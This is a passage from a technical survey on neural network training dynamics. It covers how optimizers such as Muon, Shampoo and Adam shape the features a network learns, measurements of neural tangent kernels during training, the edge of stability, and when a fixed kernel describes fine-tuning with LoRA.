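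Wadia and colleagues confirmed the complete failure in linear models and fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. When they computed the whitening from the training images alone, the networks did generalize, but worse than without whitening. For fully connected networks, a 20% gap between whitened and unwhitened data remained even at the largest dataset size. A small convolutional network reached a lower training loss with undamped Gauss-Newton than with gradient descent, but a higher test loss.

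Yoshida and Nitanda reply that the lost information is mainly how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. That information helps the network if the signal lies in high-variance directions and misleads it if the signal lies in low-variance ones. Their experiments and the earlier analysis of linear regression by Amari and colleagues support this. But Yoshida and Nitanda assume at least as many training examples as input dimensions, so their argument does not apply to the complete failure that Wadia and colleagues found with fewer examples.

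The harm also depends on when training stops. In a linear model that starts from zero, exact second-order training and whitening based on the training inputs both lead to the same final function as gradient descent, as the previous section showed for natural gradient. Any difference in test error must come from stopping early, which filters out less noise after whitening. In a nonlinear network the features also change during training, so test error can still differ at convergence.

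Wadia and colleagues' own results support a compromise between Gauss-Newton and gradient descent. They trained on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images with a preconditioner that varied between the two, and a mixture of about half each reached a lower test loss than gradient descent, in fewer steps. They suggest that discarding the relative sizes of the largest components helped on this dataset. Whitening therefore removes information, but the size and even the direction of its effect on test error depend on the data, the damping and the stopping time.

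### Muon and the order of learning

Muon, a 2024 optimizer that developers now use to train large language models, equalizes directions in the gradient rather than in the inputs. If the momentum-averaged gradient of a weight matrix has singular value decomposition U S Vᵀ, Muon updates the weights with U Vᵀ, which replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. Like Adam's, its preconditioner depends on the current gradient, so Muon has no fixed linear kernel.

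Equalizing the gradient's singular values changes the order in which features are learned. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon in two-layer linear networks. From small initial weights, gradient descent learns the target's singular values one after another, as described in the section on deep linear networks, while simplified Muon increases all of the network's singular values at the same speed. If the target values are 3 and 1, both of the network's values reach 1 at the same time, and then only the one whose target is 3 continues to grow.

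Dragutinović and colleagues argue that learning one feature at a time helps a network find structure that several tasks share. They trained a small transformer to count in a cycle from 1 to 8 with steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The version trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) also learned to count in steps of −2, while the Muon version did not. In another test, each handwritten digit came with a pixel that revealed its label. SGD relied more on the digit than Muon did when the pixel was dim, but Muon relied more on the digit when the pixel was bright. This agrees with Yoshida and Nitanda's finding that the better optimizer depends on which feature is stronger in the data.

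Small batches can restore the sequential order. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, added random noise to the gradient of a linear network. Simplified Muon moves a singular value θ with target λ at a speed proportional to the sign of λ − θ. Noise often flips this sign when the difference is small, so the average speed becomes approximately proportional to λ − θ when the noise is large. Singular values with larger targets then grow faster again.

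They also trained larger networks with Muon and measured *effective rank*, a continuous count of how many directions a matrix uses substantially. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the matrix that determines attention rose by about 42% from the smallest to the largest batch size. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. Both increases are in the direction the theory predicts.

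### Do Muon and Shampoo learn different features from Adam?

Most of the evidence above compares Muon with SGD or with itself. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with Adam in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and language models with up to 354 million parameters on web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer. The Muon models performed best on average on corrupted images and on text with typing errors, and matched or outperformed the others after adaptation to new tasks. The next table gives the effective rank of the hidden activations, averaged over 12 layers.

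| Optimizer | Language model (GPT-2, 124 million parameters) | Image transformer (ViT-S, 22 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| SGD | not tested | 3.4 |
| Muon | 16.0 | 6.9 |

These differences are large and appear in both language and vision. But Ruan and colleagues compared models after the same amount of training, not at the same loss. Muon usually trains faster, so some of its advantage may come from having made more progress by that point. They did prove that Muon separates the classes by a wider average margin than Adam at equal loss, but only for a one-layer classifier on data with a special structure.

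A higher effective rank is also not necessarily better. Ruan and colleagues associate it with features that transfer well. But in one of Dragutinović and colleagues' tests, the network trained with simplified Muon had a higher effective rank because it had memorized each combination of input and output sources separately, and it failed on new combinations. To interpret the rank, one therefore has to test what the extra directions contribute.

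Fine-tuning provides indirect evidence that the optimizers produce different models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) examines a mismatch that arises when Muon fine-tunes a model pretrained with Adam, and attributes it to the different solutions the two optimizers tend to reach. This mismatch shows that the choice of optimizer has lasting effects, but it does not identify which features differ.

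There is even less evidence about Shampoo. It multiplies the gradient matrix on both sides by inverse powers of matrices that it averages over past gradients. *Clarifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed that Shampoo's update is a Muon update with an additional correction on each side. Without averaging, and with the original exponent of −¼, the two updates are identical. Shampoo therefore plausibly changes features in a similar way to Muon, but the averaging could weaken or alter the effect.

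Eschenhagen and colleagues compared the optimizers on language models under closely matched conditions. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best Shampoo variant reached a perplexity of 14.85, compared with 15.11 for Muon and 15.96 for AdamW (lower is better). Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, and models with the same loss can rely on different features, as the single-neuron example showed. A direct test would train one model with Shampoo and another with Adam to the same loss, then compare their hidden features or plain kernels J Jᵀ. The result could still depend on the similarity measure, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists choosing a suitable one for learned representations as an open problem.

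## What kernels measured in trained networks show

For networks too complicated to solve analytically, researchers compute the kernel numerically at several points in training and compare the results. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they approximate the kernel and which of its properties they measure.

### Computing the kernel of a real network

The main obstacle to computing J Jᵀ is its size. A classifier has one output per class, so the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10 give a kernel with 500,000 rows. At four bytes per entry, it would take up a terabyte.

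Most studies compute only part of the kernel. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) computed kernels from 32 random examples. On a large set of business reviews, this took 245 seconds, while training took almost 13 hours. But a 32 × 32 matrix has only 32 eigenvalues, so it gives little information about the slow modes of the full dataset. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) found the full kernel of the language model BERT too large to compute, so they measured only the output layer's part of it.

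Linearized training avoids the matrix altogether. It replaces the network with

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

and trains θ as usual, which keeps the kernel frozen at its value for the weights θ₀. Software can evaluate the formula without storing J.

These measurements leave out the optimizer preconditioner P, so for networks trained with Adam they track the features and not the effective kernel.

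### What velocity and alignment detect

Besides ignoring scale and barely registering small eigenvalues, kernel distance does not distinguish useful changes from useless ones.

Fort and colleagues added *kernel velocity*, which is the kernel distance between two nearby times divided by the time between them:

v(t) = S(t, t + Δ)/Δ.

The measurements used Δ = 0.4 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Velocity shows when the kernel is changing, but its value depends on Δ. If the kernel turns through a small angle φ between measurements, S is 1 − cos φ, or about φ²/2. For a kernel that turns steadily, halving Δ halves φ and reduces S to about a quarter, so the measured velocity S/Δ falls by about half.

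The total change can also be large when the velocity is low. A kernel that turns by one degree every 0.4 epochs has a velocity of only 0.0004 per epoch, but if it keeps turning in the same direction, it reaches 90 degrees, the largest angle possible between two kernels, after 36 epochs. A kernel that jitters back and forth can have the same velocity with little total change, so telling the two cases apart requires comparing kernels from widely separated times.

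*Kernel–label alignment* measures whether the kernel suits the task:

A = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖).

Kernel-target alignment is the cosine of the angle between the kernel matrix K and the matrix yyᵀ, where y is the vector of labels. It equals 1 if K is proportional to yyᵀ and 1/√n if K is the identity, which is 0.022 for 2,000 examples. A high value means that the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues, so the network can fit them quickly.

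A network can fit its training labels quickly by learning the wrong features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied image datasets with misleading cues. In one of them, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A kernel that compared images only by background, with entries of +1 for matching backgrounds and −1 for different ones, would have an alignment of (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.81 with the training labels, but zero alignment with the labels of a test set with balanced backgrounds. Lim and colleagues found that such shortcuts closely matched the leading eigenfunctions of real networks' kernels, including those of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network.

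### Fast change, then slow change

Fort and colleagues made the first large set of kernel measurements on standard image classifiers. They mainly trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but also tested a wider residual network and a six-layer convolutional network. The kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs, then kept changing at a low, roughly constant velocity. Training schedules usually cut the learning rate partway through, which could by itself slow the kernel's change, so Fort and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 run at a constant learning rate and found the same pattern.

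They then trained ResNet-20 normally up to a chosen epoch and switched to linearized training. Switching after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the test error of linearized training from the start. Switching somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 essentially matched normal training for all 200 epochs.

This test favors the linearized model in two ways. The model keeps everything the network had learned before the switch, and Fort and colleagues stopped its training at the point of lowest test error. The result is good evidence that a frozen kernel can complete the training, but it does not show that the kernel would be enough without what the network had already learned.

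Linearized training also used a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the original network. To separate the effect of linearization from that of the lower learning rate, Fort and colleagues also continued training the ordinary network at 0.001 from the same epochs. When they started this in the first few epochs, the ordinary network still ended with a lower error than the linearized one. When they started later, the advantage disappeared. So early changes in the kernel matter even when the steps are small, while much of the frozen kernel's disadvantage at later epochs seems to come from the lack of large steps.

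### Is the later phase lazy?

In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a slowly changing kernel is lazy in practice. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-20, VGG-16 and LeNet) on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. After about 2,000 iterations, the distance between successive kernels fell to a low value but not to zero. This value had the same upper bound for every interval they tried between kernel measurements.

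Zhou and colleagues also measured how far the kernel moved from its value at iterations 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Each distance grew at first and then leveled off, which means the kernel kept changing but stayed within a narrow range of directions. They call this the *cone effect*.

Random noise from small batches could also keep a kernel moving within a narrow cone, so the cone alone is not evidence of useful learning. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that switched to linearized training partway through a 10,000-iteration run. Switching later generally gave better test accuracy, and the gains continued after iteration 2,000, so the slow phase was not equivalent to training with a frozen kernel.

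The two results conflict less than they may seem to. If each batch held 128 images, a common choice, 10,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 amount to about 26 epochs, and Fort and colleagues' linearized networks did not catch up until epoch 30 or later. Zhou and colleagues' experiment also does not separate the effect of changes in the kernel from that of the learning rate. They report a counterexample in which the kernel kept evolving and no clear second phase appeared.

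### Initial kernel, trained kernel and network

In a stricter test, researchers compute the network's kernel at the end of training and use only that kernel, without the network's outputs, to run kernel regression on the original labels.

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) measures the kernel of a trained network that predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting from only the proportion of each chemical element. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) tests trained kernels on 121 mostly small classification datasets.

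| Test | Fixed initial kernel | Trained kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature, mean error (Kaplan and colleagues) | 21.7 K | 2.24 K | 2.11 K |
| 121 datasets, average accuracy (Schwab and colleagues) | 82.7% | 85.1% | 79.4% |

In the second row, the figures for the fixed kernel and the network come from an earlier benchmark, so the row does not compare three versions of one network. Schwab and colleagues also reported the trained kernel's best test accuracy over a grid of settings, which makes the kernel look more accurate than it would be in practice.

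The first row compares kernels from the same type of network and shows a tenfold gap. Training clearly improved the kernel, but the gap probably overstates by how much, because the initial kernel did so badly that its regression may have been poorly tuned. Predicting zero for every material would have beaten it. Since these temperatures cannot be negative, the mean error of that guess would equal the true average temperature. That average must be below 20 K, because the network's average prediction was 17.5 K with a mean error of 2.11 K.

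### What a match does and does not show

It may seem remarkable that kernel regression can reproduce a trained network, but the trained kernel already has access to the network's function. Suppose the network ends in a linear output layer,

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ(x),

where the hⱼ are the activations of the last hidden layer. The derivative of f with respect to aⱼ is hⱼ(x), so these activations are among the kernel's features. The network's function is therefore a weighted sum of features that the kernel can use, however training produced them.

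Kernel regression finds the smallest combination of features that fits the labels, which need not have the same weights. A match therefore still shows that the final features are good enough to solve the task from the labels alone. It does not show when the kernel acquired those features, or that the outputs ever followed a fixed kernel. A match could arise from silent alignment, in which the kernel takes its final shape before the loss falls, or from a kernel that kept changing until the last step.

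A trained kernel can also help to interpret a network. Kaplan and colleagues measured the distance between two materials as

d(x, x′)² = K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′).

This distance is small if small changes in the weights affect both predictions in the same way. Two coordinates captured 92% of the variation among 16,414 materials, which suggests that training had concentrated the kernel in a few directions. CeCoIn₅ was also near YbRh₂Si₂ under the trained kernel. The two compounds share no elements, but physicists study both for the unusual behavior of their electrons. The training labels did not include this behavior. Other groupings were less clear, and Kaplan and colleagues found some difficult to label.

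### Training the kernel directly

If a good kernel is enough, one can try to train it without training the network's outputs. Schwab and colleagues adjusted a network's weights to minimize the *kernel alignment risk estimator* (KARE), which estimates the test error of kernel regression from the training data alone. Their formula can be rewritten as

KARE = (mean squared training error) / (1 − m/n)²,

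where n is the number of examples and m is the effective number of coefficients that the regression fits. If the training error is 0.01 but m is 90% of n, the estimate is 1. This discourages kernels that fit the labels only because they are flexible enough to fit anything.

The first test of KARE training used artificial data with 1,000 examples and a network of 64 hidden neurons. The kernel trained with KARE had the lowest test error in every setting, followed by the kernel of an ordinarily trained network and then by the network itself. On the 121 datasets, its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points higher than that of the ordinarily trained network's kernel, 85.45% against 85.13%. The method also shares the main weakness of kernel regression, which is that the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of examples.

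The two kernels predicted almost equally well, even though one came from fitting a network to the labels and the other from a procedure that ignored the network's outputs. This result supports the point about history.

### How large steps limit the kernel

Fort and colleagues' control experiment pointed to step size as one reason frozen kernels fall short. A large learning rate η limits how big the kernel can become. For squared loss, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights is

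JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ,

where Hᵢ contains the second derivatives of output i. The first term has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K, and the second is small when the errors are small. The largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix, the *sharpness*, is then close to the top eigenvalue of K. (If the loss is an average over n examples, K must be divided by n.) Gradient descent is stable only while the sharpness is below about 2/η.

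Above this limit the error grows, which can in turn shrink the kernel, as in the one-neuron network with finite steps. Consider f = ab with label 0 and loss ½f², so that K = a² + b². One step of gradient descent gives

f_new = (1 − ηK + η²f²) f and K_new = K − ηf²(4 − ηK).

If ηK is between 2 and 4, a small f grows at first, but K falls at every step, and faster as f grows. The table shows a run with η = 1, where the limit is K = 2.

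| Step | Size of the error | K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The loss rises more than eightyfold before it falls, and K ends near 0.18. Lewkowycz and colleagues found this behavior in wide networks in 2020 and named it the *catapult mechanism*. Gradient flow from the same start conserves a² − b², so K would end at 2.99 and training would look lazy.

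Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the sharpness of ordinary networks tends to rise during training until it reaches the limit of 2/η, and then fluctuate around that value. They called this the *edge of stability*.

### Alignment at the edge of stability

The limit restricts the kernel's largest eigenvalue but not the direction of its eigenvectors. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) measured how those directions change in a four-layer network and a small image transformer, both trained with full-batch gradient descent on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Runs with larger learning rates ended with higher kernel–label alignment at roughly the same training loss.

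Most of the increase came while the sharpness was falling. The table adds up the changes that Jiang and colleagues recorded over several cycles.

| Network | Sharpness | Steps | Total change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer | falling | 12 | +0.057 |
| Four-layer | rising | 36 | −0.015 |
| Transformer | falling | 55 | +0.021 |
| Transformer | rising | 240 | −0.010 |

These cycles cover only a short part of training, and a correlation does not establish a cause. Jiang and colleagues therefore used the *central flow*, a differential equation that follows gradient descent with its oscillations averaged out and consists of gradient flow plus a penalty on sharpness. When they removed the penalty partway through training, the alignment was lower afterward than with the penalty in place. This is strong evidence that the fall in sharpness helps raise the alignment.

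The induced preconditioner M shows how this works in a two-layer linear network. Jiang and colleagues assumed that training has reduced the hidden layer to a single direction, which makes the network equivalent to one with a single hidden neuron. With v = Xw, its kernel is

K = X(a²I + wwᵀ)Xᵀ = a²XXᵀ + vvᵀ.

Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ, and let the loss be an average over n examples. When the outputs overshoot, the errors grow along the corresponding eigenvector, and their size e soon exceeds the labels' component there. The errors in that direction are then approximately av, and one step changes ‖v‖² by about

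(ηλe²/n)(ηλa²/n − 2).

This is positive exactly when λa²/n, which approximates the sharpness, exceeds 2/η. The same overshoot shrinks a². When the oscillation dies down, the outputs av are close to the labels again, so v points along the labels. The term vvᵀ is now larger relative to a²XXᵀ, so the kernel has turned toward the labels. Jiang and colleagues proved this for data with one oscillating direction.

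Wang and colleagues had earlier found a related threshold with stochastic gradient descent. In a two-layer network with 1,500 hidden neurons and 2,000 training examples, one eigenvalue, whose eigenvector aligned with the labels, separated from the rest only above a certain learning rate. With only the learning rate changed, the network's test error was 0.37 at a small rate and 0.24 at a large one, compared with 0.32 for regression with its initial kernel.

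### Consequences for gradient-flow analyses

Gradient flow has no step size, so it cannot predict catapults or the edge of stability. The conserved balances and mirror-flow potentials from the earlier sections describe gradient descent accurately only while the step size η times the kernel's top eigenvalue stays well below 2.

This condition matters in ordinary training, since Fort and colleagues found that their networks' sharpness exceeded 2/η for a period early in training. One can check for the problem by tracking the kernel's top eigenvalue, using J P Jᵀ as the kernel if the optimizer has a constant preconditioner P.

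Adding a sharpness penalty, as the central flow does, makes a differential equation accurate again, but the conservation laws no longer hold. In the two-weight model, the sharpness at a solution is a² + b², so penalizing it is the same as weight decay, which shrinks the imbalance between the layers.

### When a fixed kernel describes fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a pretrained model is the practical setting where a fixed kernel is most likely to describe training well. A model that already nearly solves the task needs only small changes to its outputs, so its kernel may move little. Malladi and colleagues proved that prompt-based fine-tuning of very wide networks is lazy if the pretrained model's errors on the new task vanish as the width grows. Meeting this condition requires a prompt that turns the task into something the model has already learned to do.

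Their tests on RoBERTa-base checked whether regression with the pretrained kernel could solve each task, which they defined as reaching 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning. It did so consistently on 12 of 14 tasks. They also tested whether fine-tuning itself behaved like a kernel method, which required the kernel to stay roughly fixed and the linearized model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Only eight tasks met both conditions.

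Removing the prompt widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been within 3. Most of the failures also involved awkward prompts. The prompt for classifying questions by type was just a colon. Some prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another produced ungrammatical text. On one such task, with 64 examples per class, the kernel reached 60.4% and fine-tuning reached 68.7%.

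Learning rate may also affect whether fine-tuning is lazy. On a news-classification task, the kernel predicted well, but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would also have solved the task, but that the best-performing run used a larger one.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to make fine-tuning lazier by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which pulls the weights toward their pretrained values θ₀. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which trains only a low-rank addition to each chosen weight matrix. The table gives their results on movie-review sentiment.

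| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap between network and linearized outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty (λ = 10) reduces the movement of the weights by 87%, but it shrinks the gap between the network and its linearization by only 17%. A weak penalty widens that gap. Keeping the weights close to their starting point is therefore an unreliable way to keep the kernel fixed.

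They also proposed using the pretrained kernel to predict how well fine-tuning will work. Across four tasks, accuracy tended to be lower when the slightly regularized kernel had a larger ratio between its largest and smallest eigenvalues. Four tasks are weak evidence, especially since they differ in many other ways. When they kept the task fixed and changed which layers they trained, the ratio often varied severalfold while accuracy hardly changed.

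LoRA itself need not change the kernel much. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, with one initialized randomly and the other at zero. At the start, the gradient for the zero matrix is a random projection of the gradient for the full weight matrix. The kernel consists of inner products of gradients, which a random projection approximately preserves if it keeps enough dimensions. Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if its rank is high enough. The result explains LoRA's success only on tasks where full fine-tuning is lazy.

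Newer methods build on this approximation. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the linearized model to match full fine-tuning more closely, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) derives separate kernels for individual token positions to save memory. Both depend on the linear approximation being accurate for the task.

Treating the kernel as fixed during fine-tuning is not always accurate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of tweets and tracked the output layer's contribution to the kernel. Its largest eigenvalue first fell and then rose, while the corresponding eigenvector became more aligned with the labels. Within a few epochs, fine-tuning had changed the model's pretrained features.
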